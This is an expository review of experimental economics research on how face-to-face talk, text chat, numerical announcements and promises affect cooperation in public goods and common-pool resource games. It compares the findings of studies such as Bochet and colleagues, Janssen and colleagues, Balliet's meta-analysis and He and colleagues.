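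Five minutes of talk brought average giving to 96 percent. In the tenth and last round, when nobody could respond to a breach, 25 of the 32 players who had talked without the option to punish still gave everything. Players in the silent groups were giving 19 percent by then. Fear of what the others would do next can explain some of the earlier gifts, but not those in the last round. Bochet and colleagues suggest that players who gave fully until the last round and then gave nothing had been imitating cooperators for strategic reasons. They add that some of these players may have expected the others to stop giving.

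After one discussion, the Brown students earned almost all of the possible gain, but Indiana groups with 25 tokens earned only 55 percent. The Brown students had less to work out, since the best agreement was to give everything. They also had less to gain by breaking it. A player who kept all 10 dollars while the others gave theirs earned 22 dollars instead of 16, whereas the most profitable way to break the optimal Indiana agreement more than doubled a user's gain from the lake.

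Because the Brown students who talked were already close to the maximum, their results could not show whether punishment helps when talk falls short. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, studied this with a game whose returns, like those of the Indiana lake, vary from one unit to the next. They found that punishment raised neither cooperation nor the resource's yield, whether or not the players could talk. Talk was significantly more effective, and groups that could talk did not need punishment.

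This is hard to reconcile with the Indiana groups that reached 85 percent with one discussion and fines. The most likely explanation is that fines help only when the temptation to break an agreement is strong and people cannot meet again to deal with a breach. If they can keep meeting, a reproach costs nothing and has much of the same effect.

### When the resource grows back

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, replaced the Indiana lake, which refills every round, with a resource that users could destroy. Five people moved figures around a grid of 29 by 29 cells on a screen and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens, which filled a quarter of the grid. A group that grabbed everything at once would collect only a few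 more than 210. A group could expect about 665 with the best strategy, which was to keep half the grid full for most of the period and harvest the remaining tokens just before the end.

Participants talked by text chat, not face to face, before a period began. In periods with punishment, they could give up one of their own tokens at any moment to remove two from another participant. Each of the 33 groups played six periods. In three consecutive periods they could talk, punish or do both, and in the other three they could do neither. Half of the treatments began with the three periods without talk or punishment, and half ended with them, which made it possible to see what happened after talk stopped.

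Groups that started with neither talk nor punishment emptied the grid of tokens in about 90 seconds and then had nothing left to harvest. They depleted it even faster in the second and third periods. A player who held back mostly left tokens for the other four to take.

Groups that could talk harvested more slowly and collected more. They agreed on when and where to harvest, and a common plan was for everyone to wait for a fixed time before taking anything. Waiting makes sense because the grid starts only a quarter full, and the agreement is easy to police because anyone who collects a token early does so visibly. Janssen and colleagues estimated statistically that a group that started in silence would collect about 270 tokens in its third silent period and about 440 in its third period with talk, which is still only two thirds of the maximum.

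Earnings did not drop significantly when the experimenters removed the chat after three periods, but with only five groups in that treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. In the pooled estimates, groups that had talked earlier still collected significantly more than groups that never had, which is stronger evidence that the effect lasted.

Punishment had no such benefit. Groups earned less when they moved from periods with neither talk nor punishment to periods with punishment alone. Groups with both talk and punishment did well at first, but their earnings fell significantly once they lost both. The fall occurred in groups that had punished someone, and Janssen and colleagues infer that punishing erodes an agreement. That may be right, but groups whose agreements were already weak would also have had more reason to punish.

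The experimenters' explanation for why punishment failed without talk is more convincing. A player who lost two tokens could not tell whether they were being punished for harvesting too fast, harvesting in the wrong place or already having too many tokens. Punished players slowed down if their group had been able to talk, but behaved no differently from other players if it had not. Participants in the groups that could not talk also said they were reluctant to punish because they feared retaliation, a reason nobody gave in the groups that could talk.

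DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2021), in *Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance*, used the same game to study why some agreements last after communication ends. They put 41 groups of four through a silent phase, a phase with communication and another silent phase. The groups destroyed the resource in the first phase, and most set up their own rules once they could communicate. Groups that made decisions democratically reported the most trust, especially if they used praise to encourage compliance. Shaming and threats backfired except in democratic groups. Together, these features of the groups and their members' attitudes accounted for 47 percent of the variation in how well groups restrained themselves after communication ended.

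The Indiana participants also shamed each other, apparently to good effect, but they could meet again before the next round. A threat may work as long as people can repeat it, then do harm once they no longer can. DeCaro and colleagues did not assign groups to be democratic or to use praise, so it is also possible that people who got along well had less need for threats.

### Combining the results of many experiments

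In 1995, David Sally carried out an early meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments, pooling the results of separate studies to estimate an average effect. Bochet and colleagues describe it as a review of 37 experiments and report that people often gave everything they had after talking face to face.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation and found an average of d = 1.01. The measure d is the difference in average cooperation with and without communication, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals typically differ from the average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a d of 1 means that about 84 percent of those who communicated were more cooperative than the average person who did not.

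The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). On the same assumption, those figures correspond to about 89 and 68 percent. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, which is a little surprising because a larger group has more people to persuade and makes cheating easier to hide. However, even large laboratory groups are tiny compared with most fishing communities.

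Balliet found no significant difference between communication only before a repeated game and communication that continued during it. In the Indiana experiments, repeated discussion worked clearly better than a single discussion. Both findings can be right, because continued talk may matter most when temptation is strong and breaches are common, and that effect might not show up in an average over many games.

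For comparison, *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* pools 187 estimates of the effects of incentives and gives a d of 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Talk appears to have a larger effect than either, but the estimates for talk and for incentives come from different sets of experiments, so the gap could reflect the games as much as the remedies. The estimates also measure cooperation rather than earnings, which makes punishment look more beneficial. In the Brown experiment, punishment substantially raised giving but slightly lowered earnings.

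In the broadest analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (2024), Jin, Spadaro and Balliet gathered six decades of research on nine features of social dilemmas. They first compared average cooperation across 2,340 results with almost 230,000 participants, then examined 909 results from experiments that changed one feature and kept the rest of the study the same. Sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most. Features such as payment, or whether people decided simultaneously or in turn, made no consistent difference.

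With this many studies, it is very unlikely that the effect of talk is specific to one laboratory or one set of payoffs. The size of the effect is less certain, because d depends on how much people vary. The same increase in cooperation produces a larger d in a game where people behave more alike, and d can't be converted into a real quantity such as tonnes of fish. Differences between kinds of talk are also less certain than the average effect. Experiments with face-to-face discussion may differ from experiments with written messages in group size, stakes or how long people talked, and a comparison between studies can't fully separate these influences.

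Most of these studies share a bias that adding more studies like them does not correct. The participants are largely students who have never met and who take their earnings home after an hour or two. A pooled estimate can be very precise for such people and still be wrong for neighbours who have fished the same lake for thirty years, who may trust each other more than strangers do, or much less.

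Jin and colleagues also analyzed only prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, where players do not have to work out the right total before they promise to keep to it. The laboratory evidence that talk helps people both work out the total and keep to it comes from far fewer groups, including the 33 that Janssen and colleagues observed and the 41 in the experiment by DeCaro and colleagues.

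## Speech, text chat and numerical signals compared

In Balliet's pooled estimates, face-to-face discussion raised cooperation much more than written messages did, but the studies also differed in other ways. To find out which features of a medium matter, experimenters have to keep the game the same and change only how people communicate. People around a table exchange numbers and words, hear each other's tone of voice, see each other's faces and know who is speaking. Text chat removes the voices and faces, and a numerical announcement also removes the words.

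### Words and numbers

The Brown University experiment by Bochet and colleagues included two media besides face-to-face talk, with the same public goods game and groups of four. Some groups exchanged anonymous typed messages in a chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. In other groups, students could type only the amount they might give, and they did this before every round. They saw one another's figures and could revise their own until time ran out.

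| Medium | Communication before | First round | Average of ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face talk | Round 1 | 10 | 9.62 | 7.81 |
| Text chat | Rounds 1, 4 and 7 | 9.33 | 8.14 | 5.21 |
| Numbers | Every round | 6.57 | 4.68 | 1.95 |
| None | – | 6.29 | 4.75 | 1.94 |

*Average amount given, out of 10 experimental dollars, in groups that could not punish.*

Chat was far better than silence and somewhat worse than speech, though the difference from speech was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Numerical announcements made no difference on average. Lack of time can't explain this, because students had 40 to 90 seconds for announcements in each round, or more than six minutes in total, while the face-to-face groups had five minutes. In 1997, Rick Wilson and Jane Sell also found numerical announcements ineffective, in a game where players could not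 revise them.

About a third of the chat messages had nothing to do with the game. Of the rest, around a quarter were about which strategy would pay best, and in most of the others students committed to the plan or encouraged the group. Students who could send only numbers had no way to express any of this.

The comparison between chat and speech is imperfect because the chat groups communicated three times and the others once. Giving averaged 9.25 dollars in the rounds directly after a chat, then fell to 7.75 and 6.92 in the rounds just before the next one. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some students cheated in those rounds because they expected to repair the damage in the next chat. One student went from giving everything to giving nothing just before a chat, then begged the others to believe it had been a typing error. Renegotiation theory predicts this kind of behaviour, but the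 Indiana experiments did not show it. However, giving also fell in round 9, when no further chat was coming, so the agreements may simply have weakened with time after each chat.

### Faces and voices

The Brown results suggest that people can cooperate well without seeing or hearing each other. *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation* (Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann, 2003) came to a different conclusion. It compared seven versions of a ten-round public goods game for groups of four that differed only in the communication before play.

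Groups that met around a table or by video conference gave everything until the final rounds. Groups that talked over an audio link gave only slightly more than silent groups, and groups whose members saw each other on screens without talking did no better than silent ones. What people said was very similar across the media. The experimenters concluded that people need to see each other while they talk, and speculated that this reflects human evolution, since early humans could communicate only face to face. Their experiment supports the first claim, at least for people in separate rooms, but does not test the evolutionary explanation.

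The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results from the chat groups at Brown, who communicated without faces or voices. Bochet and colleagues point out that the Brown students sat in one room and could see that their unknown partners were real people, whereas Brosig and Weimann took great care to isolate participants. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis also found that physical isolation lowers contributions. Another possible explanation, which neither experiment tests, is that four strangers on an audio link have trouble telling who has agreed to what, whereas in the chat room a letter identified the writer of each message.

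*The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther, 2025) reviewed 21 experiments on communication media and found no clear explanation for the advantage of face-to-face talk. Two of the experiments, by Kevin Rockmann and Gregory Northcraft, used groups of two, four or six. In a disarmament game, video produced about as much cooperation as meeting in person and more than text. In a business dilemma, video did no better than text, and both did worse than meeting in person. The video image refreshed only every three or four seconds, so these results are weak evidence about modern video calls.

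Two other experiments in the review suggest that voices and faces matter most when people make promises. In a bargaining game for pairs, players who moved second broke their agreement about four times as often after text chat as after a video conversation. In a trust game, other researchers presented the same words as text, audio or video. Hearing the voice made listeners significantly more trusting only if the message contained a promise. That experiment measured whether listeners believed promises, not whether speakers kept them.

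A more recent experiment, *Communication and Channel Use in Virtual Work* (Walther, 2025), compared teams that talked online by audio alone, by audio with profile photos on the screen, or by video. Teams with photos cooperated less than either of the other groups, so adding visual information can reduce cooperation. The teams played a weakest-link game, in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the team, so a member who expects the others to work hard does best to work hard too. The result is therefore about coordination, and shows little about whether people keep a promise when they would earn more by breaking it.

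### Why the studies of text disagree

In Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's *Some Consequences of E-mail vs. Face-to-Face Communication in Experiment* (1998), groups of five communicated before each of the first eight rounds of a social dilemma. The e-mail groups gave much more than groups that could not communicate, but 24 percent less than the face-to-face groups, compared with a 15 percent shortfall for chat at Brown. Cooperation declined when the groups had fewer opportunities to communicate. In a version of the game without a conflict between individual and group interests, e-mail and speech did equally well, which suggests that the e-mail users understood the game but had more trouble trusting each other.

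Text worked nearly as well as speech in an experiment at the University of Hawaii. In *Facebook-to-Facebook*, Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015) had students play ten silent rounds of a public goods game. The students then joined new groups of four, communicated once for ten minutes, and played ten more rounds with the same group. Some groups talked around a table, some used anonymous text chat, and others posted in a private Facebook group where they could see names and profile pictures. After communicating, members gave an average of 9.89 tokens out of 10 in the groups that talked, 9.22 in those that used text chat and 9.14 in those that used Facebook, compared with 3.63 in groups that could not communicate. The differences between the three media were not statistically significant. In 23 of the 25 groups that communicated, members gave everything until the second-last round, with only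 occasional lapses.

Abatayo and colleagues suggest that young adults have become as good at building trust online as in person. All their participants had Facebook accounts, and most used the site daily. Familiarity may well help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because chat was already fairly effective at Brown by 2002, before Facebook existed. The Hawaii students also had an advantage over the Brown students because they had already played ten rounds without communication and seen how little they earned.

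The software probably explains part of the difference between e-mail and chat. In a chat room, everyone sees the same messages in the same order. E-mail users have to open messages one at a time, may read them in different orders, and can be in several discussions at once. This can make it hard for a group to reach an agreement even if all its members want one.

Some of the disagreement may also come from a few unsuccessful groups. In Hawaii, one of the eight Facebook groups never discussed the game, and one of the seven chat groups agreed to give everything but did not follow through. If the other six chat groups gave nearly everything, that group could have brought the average down to 9.22 by giving about half its tokens. At Brown, one of the twelve chat groups did especially badly, and without it the difference between chat and speech is not statistically significant. But a single group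 could have lowered the Brown average by at most 0.83 dollars, and the gap between chat and speech was 1.48 dollars, or 2.60 in the last round. Chat agreements at Brown therefore seem to have been somewhat weaker in general, particularly in the last round, when nobody had a future round to worry about.

The amount of conversation seems to matter less. In a separate trust game, Abatayo and colleagues counted about 121 messages in the face-to-face groups, 76 in the chat groups and 35 in the Facebook groups, but all three media increased trust by similar amounts. A group may need only a few messages to settle on a simple plan.

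### Promises and one-way messages

Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, looked more closely at why numerical announcements had failed at Brown. Students adjusted their announcements towards those of their group, and those who announced more tended to give more, whereas in a babbling equilibrium they would have ignored the numbers.

The most successful groups with numerical announcements gave more than the most successful silent groups, and the least successful gave less than the least successful silent groups. Some students used the numbers to coordinate, while others announced high figures to exploit people who believed them. For each dollar that a group's members gave, on average, below their announcements in the first four rounds, the group gave about 95 cents less per member in rounds 5 to 9. People who lied early may have been less cooperative anyway, so the lies may not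 have caused the whole decline.

Bochet and Putterman then tested whether numbers fail because they do not express a commitment. After the announcements, each student could send a ready-made sentence promising to give a specific amount, or state that they did not wish to make a promise. Eleven groups of four played this version, and another eleven played it with the option to punish. Promises did not significantly raise giving without punishment. Among groups that could punish, those that could also make promises gave and earned more than those that could only announce numbers, although the difference in giving was significant only at the 10 percent level. Students punished broken promises more heavily than low giving alone.

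This is weaker support for promises than it might seem, because students who can punish a broken promise are not relying on talk alone to keep the agreement. However, the experiment may have made promises look less serious than they would in conversation. The instructions stated that the computer would not stop anyone from giving a different amount, and students chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this in every session. Students also chose their promises from a menu, which is different from deciding to give one's word. The result shows that adding a promise to a number is not always enough, but promises may still matter in free conversation.

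Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, allowed free-form messages but prevented an exchange of promises. In each group of four, only one randomly chosen member could write to the others, who could not reply. The messages substantially increased giving in a ten-round public goods game. The median group gave its entire endowment, whether messages were sent before every round or only before the first. The effect of a single message persisted, and messages also increased giving in one-round games, where nobody could gain from building a reputation. The students sat at terminals where they could not see each other, so text can evidently work without a view of the other participants.

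One-way text can succeed in this game because the best plan is simple and the other players do not need to negotiate. The experiment shows that mutual promises are unnecessary, but it does not rule out an effect of promises, because the writer can still make a personal one.

The table compares the media by what they transmit. "Possible" means the medium does not reveal identities, but people could say who they were.

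| Medium | Numbers | Free language | Voice | Face | Identity | Effect on giving in public goods games and similar dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent view of the others | No | No | No | Yes | By sight | No gain over silence (Brosig and Weimann) |
| Numerical announcements | Yes | No | No | No | No | 4.68 out of 10, against 4.75 in silence (Bochet and colleagues) |
| Numbers with a ready-made promise | Yes | No | No | No | No | No significant gain without punishment; a gain with it (Bochet and Putterman) |
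| Text from one member | Yes | One writer | No | No | No | Median group gave everything (Koukoumelis and colleagues) |
| E-mail | Yes | Yes | No | No | Possible | 24 percent below speech (Frohlich and Oppenheimer) |
| Anonymous text chat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 8.14 out of 10 (Bochet and colleagues); 9.22 (Abatayo and colleagues) |
| Facebook group | Yes | Yes | No | Photo | Yes | 9.14 out of 10 (Abatayo and colleagues) |
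| Audio conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible | Slightly above silence (Brosig and Weimann) |
| Video conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By sight | About the same as speech (Brosig and Weimann) |
| Face-to-face talk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By sight | 9.62 out of 10 (Bochet and colleagues); 9.89 (Abatayo and colleagues) |

Apart from the audio conference, every medium that allowed free language clearly increased cooperation. Adding a voice or a face had less consistent effects.

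### Text and common-pool resources

Communicating by text is harder when people who share a common-pool resource must also work out the right total. In 1996, Elena Rocco and Massimo Warglien had people play the Indiana game using electronic messages instead of face-to-face meetings, and the messages were far less effective. Participants wrote over one another instead of reading and replying. In later work with a similar game, Rocco found that the first person to propose a plan face to face often became the group's leader, while e-mail groups had trouble settling on a leader. The poor results may reflect both the disorder of e-mail and the difficulty of the task.

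Text chat can help even when people can destroy the resource they share. In *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) again used the grid of regrowing tokens and groups of five people. Five groups played three periods without communicating, then three with a four-minute chat before each. They collected an average of 271 tokens per period without chat and 480 with it. In the last period they collected 520, or 78 percent of the estimated maximum. No groups met face to face, so the results don't show whether speech would have closed the remaining gap.

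In other groups, participants could chat only while they were harvesting, so anyone who stopped to type had less time to collect tokens. Chat still increased harvests, but significantly less than chatting beforehand did. Silent groups empty the grid quickly, so people who type during the harvest may agree on restraint only after much of the resource is gone.

Janssen and colleagues also varied how much participants could see. Some saw the whole grid, while others saw only the tokens and people within six cells, which made breaches harder to notice. With the same kind of chat, the limited view did not significantly change how much communication helped. Each version had only four to seven groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the timing of the conversation appears to have mattered more than a full view of what everyone was taking.

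## Experiments that test why talk works

In a free conversation, people can explain the game to one another, get acquainted, make promises and judge who is likely to cooperate. Comparing speech with text doesn't separate the effects of these activities, since most of them are possible in a chat room too. Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why talk increases cooperation, and each leads to a testable prediction.

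| Explanation | How talk would increase cooperation | What experiments should find if this explains most of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | People see that everyone loses if all of them act selfishly | Information without discussion works about as well as talk |
| Group identity | People start to care about the group's earnings | Talk about any topic helps, but only when the group's own members benefit |
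| Promises | People feel bound to do what they said they would do | Talk has much less effect if nobody may make a promise |
| Type recognition | People who are willing to cooperate if others do learn whom they can rely on | Talk makes people better at predicting what others will do |
| Fear of reproach | People expect a scolding if they break the agreement | Talk has little effect if nobody can find out who broke it |

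Several of these explanations may be true at once. A promise, for example, can bind the speaker and also help the listener judge how cooperative the speaker is. Experimenters have therefore tried to block one process at a time by restricting what people talk about, when they talk or who speaks.

### Talk about an unrelated topic

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee reported an early test of why talk works in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma situation* (1977). Some groups could discuss only an unrelated question, how many people in a particular US state belonged to each income level. The cooperation rate was 35 percent in these groups and 27 percent in groups that could not talk. Only groups that could discuss the dilemma itself cooperated clearly more. If talk worked mainly by turning strangers into acquaintances, discussing incomes should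 have helped more than it did.

However, these participants already knew about the game and had to avoid the subject that was probably on everyone's mind. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) avoided this problem in an experiment with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, in groups of four. A third of the villagers talked about farming before they heard anything about a game. Another third learned the rules first and then talked freely, and the rest did not talk. Each person then received 10 coins and decided once how many to give to the group. The experimenters doubled the gifts and divided them equally.

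Villagers who had not talked gave an average of 3.31 coins, compared with 4.14 after talking about farming and 5.46 after freely discussing the game. Talking about farming produced 39 percent of the increase that discussing the game did, but that smaller increase was not statistically significant on its own. Both kinds of talk had a clear effect in groups with few friends or relatives, but neither had a significant effect in groups made up entirely of friends and relatives. This pattern supports a modest role for social closeness, which many of the villagers already had before the experiment.

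The Namibian results also count against better understanding as the main reason talk works. Free discussion did improve understanding, since 90 percent of the villagers who had it answered two questions about the rules correctly, compared with 74 percent of those who had not talked. But villagers who got the answers wrong gave more, on average, than those who got them right. This makes sense in a public goods game, because people who understand the rules also understand that they earn more by keeping their coins.

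Fear of reproach doesn't explain the increase well either. The villagers put their coins in sealed envelopes and the experimenters recorded only ID numbers, so nobody could tell what a neighbour had given.

### Group identity against promises

Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988), in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, tested group identity and promises, the two explanations that earlier work had not ruled out. They divided participants into two groups and told some of them that any money they gave up would go to their own group, and others that it would go to the other group. Discussion substantially increased giving when the money went to a person's own group, but had little effect when it went to the other group. Talk therefore did not make people more generous in general, as it might have if it worked by reminding them to be good. Group identity predicts this result, but promises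 could also produce it, because people make promises to the members of their own group.

The researchers also found that cooperation was higher in groups where every member had promised to cooperate. In the other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who had not. One interpretation is that people feel bound by a promise only if everyone else has made it too, much as in the game-theory models where a player loses something by breaking a promise only if the partner keeps theirs. But the researchers did not assign groups to promise unanimously, so the groups in which everyone was willing to promise may have been more cooperative from the start.

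Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, tested whether discussion increases cooperation through group identity or through promises. They varied how much one person's cooperation would help the group. Someone who cooperates out of concern for the group has little reason to do so when it would not help, but someone who has promised to cooperate is still bound by that promise. Discussion increased cooperation by about the same amount regardless of how much cooperating would help, which supports promises over identity.

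Other evidence suggests that group identity has only a small effect. Mulford, Jackson and Svedsäter (2008), in *Encouraging cooperation*, found that merely sorting people into groups created some solidarity, but the effect was relatively weak. Cooperation increased more after people had worked together on an unrelated task in which coordination had real consequences. They concluded that such a task makes people think of cooperation as normal. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, likewise argues that talk works by activating social norms, not by creating a group identity.

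### Pairs who meet with and without promises

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) measured several of these effects in one experiment at the University of Amsterdam. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as the two fishers sharing a lake, but in euros.

All the pairs met face to face, so every student knew that their partner would see them. In the baseline version, they met in silence for ten seconds after making their choices. In the silent version, they did this before choosing. In the other two versions, partners talked for two minutes before choosing. In one, they could say anything. In the other, they could discuss the game, fairness or themselves, but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, such as "I promise to cooperate".

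| Version | Students in the analysis | Cooperated | Average stated chance that the partner would cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent meeting after choosing | 56 | 21% | 34% |
| Silent meeting before choosing | 74 | 24% | 37% |
| Talk without promises | 72 | 43% | 55% |
| Free talk | 74 | 77% | 70% |

*Results from He and colleagues. The last column gives the students' estimates after the meeting.*

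In an experiment by Simin He and colleagues, seeing the partner beforehand did not significantly affect cooperation. Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey had earlier found that silent identification increased cooperation, but their experiment compared people who saw each other with people who never did. He and her colleagues suspect that Bohnet and Frey's participants, who were classmates, were protecting their reputations.

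Talk without promises increased cooperation by 19 percentage points, and allowing promises added another 34. Of the 74 students who could make promises, 61 did, and 54 of those kept their promises. Only three of the 13 who made no promise cooperated.

From these figures, promises seem to explain more than half of the total increase of 56 points. A promise can work in two ways. The person who makes it may feel bound by it, and the person who hears it may cooperate because they are more confident in their partner. To separate the two, He and colleagues looked at how often students cooperated at each level of confidence in their partner. In all versions, students who were more confident cooperated more. At the same level of confidence, they cooperated about equally often in the three versions without promises, and more often when they could make promises.

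The researchers then estimated how often students would have cooperated if free talk had made them more confident without binding them. They took the confidence that each student reported after free talk and calculated how often equally confident students had cooperated in the other versions, which was 62.4 percent of the time. The actual rate after free talk was 14.6 points higher, and He and colleagues attribute this difference, 26 percent of the total increase, to commitment and the remaining 74 percent to type recognition.

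The 74 percent covers all the additional confidence that talk created, including confidence in promises, so it doesn't follow that promises account for only the remaining quarter of the effect. By the same arithmetic, confidence accounts for more than half of the 34 points that came with the freedom to promise. That confidence was justified only because most students kept their word. If nobody felt bound by promises, a promise would soon stop being a useful sign of a partner's intentions, and much of the effect attributed to type recognition would disappear too.

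Type recognition in the narrower sense means telling cooperative people from uncooperative ones. This can increase cooperation even if it does not make people more optimistic on average. Suppose someone cooperates only if they think their partner is at least 60 percent likely to cooperate. If they put that chance at 40 percent for everybody, they never cooperate. If a conversation leads them to put it at 80 percent for a third of partners and 20 percent for the rest, the average is still 40 percent, but they now cooperate with a third of their partners.

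The students had some of this ability. After free talk, they put the chance of cooperation an average of 37 points higher for partners who went on to cooperate than for partners who defected. After talk without promises, the difference was 16 points, significant only at the 10 percent level, and after a silent meeting it was about two points. Students did not base their estimates on the partner's sex or attractiveness, and neither trait reliably predicted what the partner would do.

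The exact division into 74 and 26 percent deserves less weight than the four cooperation rates. Students who met before choosing stated their confidence only after they had chosen, so some defectors may have reported low confidence to justify their choice. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that students' beliefs predicted their partners' choices, which wouldn't have happened if those beliefs merely reflected the students' own choices. This doesn't show that all of the link between belief and choice is causal. They also excluded 13 pairs who had made promises against the rules. Including all participants changes the rates only slightly, except in the silent version, where cooperation rises to 33 percent.

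Talk also affected people who are normally selfish, who can be fairly reliable once they have given their word. In a separate task, the researchers classified the students as selfish or social by how they divided money between themselves and somebody else. Selfish students cooperated much less than social ones in the baseline version, but the gap was small or absent in the other versions. After free talk, 86 percent of the selfish students made a promise, and they kept it 84 percent of the time.

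### From pairs to groups

A fishing community can't rely on type recognition as easily as two students can, because each person has to judge more people. In a group of eight, that means judging seven others, and one mistake may be enough to spoil the agreement. In the Amsterdam experiment, people kept about 89 percent of promises. If promises in a group of eight were equally reliable and each person decided independently, the chance that all seven others would keep theirs would be about 43 percent.

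In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) gives other reasons not to treat pairs as small groups. In a pair, all the harm from defection falls on one person, whereas in a large group it is spread over many. Two players also always know who defected, while a member of a larger group may be able to hide. Guilt towards a particular person should therefore be stronger in pairs. In many games, though, a single defector in a group can't wipe out everything the others gain by cooperating.

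A group also has to agree on a plan, which takes almost no effort when there are only two people and two options. To see how much this matters, researchers have to look at how groups use their discussion time.

### Supplying the parts of a discussion separately

Previous researchers read transcripts to find out what successful groups talked about. This can't show what makes talk effective, because cooperative people may have different conversations from uncooperative people. In *Structuring Communication Effectively*, Koessler, Ortiz-Riomalo and colleagues (2021) instead took four elements that often appear in such transcripts and gave them to groups that could not talk.

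The 560 participants, all students at the University of Osnabrück, played a public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 points per round, and every point given returned 0.4 points to each member of the group. All groups played ten rounds in silence. Some groups then received one or more of the elements, some chatted freely by text for ten minutes, and some received nothing. The same groups then played ten more rounds.

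The first element explained the problem. Students saw how giving had changed in their own group and read that people tend to give less when they notice others holding back. The second let them explore what everyone would earn if all members gave everything, if all gave nothing, or if each did as they pleased. In the third, they voted on which of these strategies the group should follow. In the last, they could type out a promise to give all 20 points in every round, and the group then saw who had promised. Neither the vote nor the promise was binding.

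| What groups received after ten silent rounds | Average group giving before, out of 80 | Average group giving after, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 30 |
| Explanation of the problem | 41 | 45 |
| Possible strategies | 31 | 39 |
| Strategies and a vote | 33 | 53 |
| Explanation, strategies and a vote | 42 | 70 |
| All of these and a chance to promise | 34 | 68 |
| Free text chat | 31 | 75 |

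*Results from Koessler and colleagues, with 20 groups in each row.*

Neither the explanation nor the list of strategies had a significant effect on its own once the researchers accounted for earlier giving. Adding a vote to the strategies made the biggest difference. Adding the explanation as well increased giving further, so understanding seems to help once people also have a way to agree. The chance to promise did not significantly increase giving beyond the other three elements, and giving fell faster over time in groups that had it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that broken promises may have disappointed people.

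The conclusion that agreement on a common strategy matters most is well supported, but the vote also showed members what the others wanted, which is information about their types. If the members did not all vote for giving everything, the experimenters asked them to vote again, which gently hinted that full giving was the right answer. A promise could also add little after the vote, because people who had just voted for full giving had already expressed an intention to give.

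Free chat still produced the best results. Groups that chatted gave the full 80 points in 83 percent of the later rounds, compared with 69 percent for groups that received all four elements, though average giving did not differ significantly between the two conditions after adjusting for earlier giving. Assistants could match only 42 percent of the 893 chat messages to the four elements. About as many were small talk, such as jokes, greetings and questions about what others were studying. The small talk may have built trust, as the conversations about farming in Namibia seem to have done, or the students may have had time to spare after agreeing on an easy plan.

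### Messages from outsiders and from one member

Two experiments suggest that the effect of an argument for cooperating depends on who makes it. In their comparison of media, Brosig and Weimann had some participants listen to people outside their group without being able to respond. This was not an effective way to increase cooperation. According to Koessler and colleagues, an experiment by Jordi Brandts and co-workers found that advice increased giving when it came from a fellow player but not when it came from an expert.

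Messages from outsiders can sometimes help, however. Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski (1976), in *On Getting People To Cooperate When Facing A Social Dilemma*, tested whether a moral appeal from experimenters could increase cooperation among people who could not communicate with each other, and concluded that it could. An appeal to conscience may give people a reason to cooperate that an explanation of the payoffs does not.

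By contrast, Koukoumelis and colleagues let one group member, who would gain or lose along with the others, send written messages. In the version with only one round, average giving rose from 6.9 to 14.6 out of 25. Mutual promises can't explain the increase, because only one member could write, and senders rarely made promises themselves. Fear of personal reproach can't explain it either, because senders could not identify themselves or threaten anyone, and the list of contributions that players saw afterwards had no names.

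In the repeated games, the most successful senders usually proposed that everyone give everything and stressed that the whole group should do the same. People who receive such a message know what to do and have some reason to think that others will do it too. They may become more confident in the group without learning much about any individual. This is another reason to read the 74 percent in the Amsterdam experiment as an effect of general confidence, not only of skill at judging character.

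### Guilt and the wish to keep one's word

Experimenters have also tested whether people keep promises because they are reluctant to let down someone who expects cooperation (guilt aversion) or because they dislike breaking their word in itself.

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust a second. Without trust, each gets 5 dollars. If trusted, the second player can take 14 dollars and leave the first with nothing, or accept 10 dollars and give the first a five-in-six chance of getting 12. When second players could send a message beforehand, 67 percent chose the generous option, compared with 44 percent without messages. Those who thought the first player expected generosity were more likely to be generous. This fits guilt aversion, but people who already intend to be generous may also assume that others expect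 it of them.

*Why do people keep their promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two motives by switching partners. Pairs exchanged messages, and then half of the deciding players got a new partner. These players knew about the switch and could see what their new partner had been told, but the new partner did not know about the switch. A deciding player could therefore face someone who expected generosity because of another player's promise. If people mainly want to avoid disappointing others, they should honour that expectation as much as one they created themselves.

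In Vanberg's experiment, people who had made a promise were generous about three quarters of the time if they kept the same partner, but only a little more than half the time if they were switched to a new one, even when the new partner had received a promise from somebody else. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, and that expectations alone can't explain the effect of promises.

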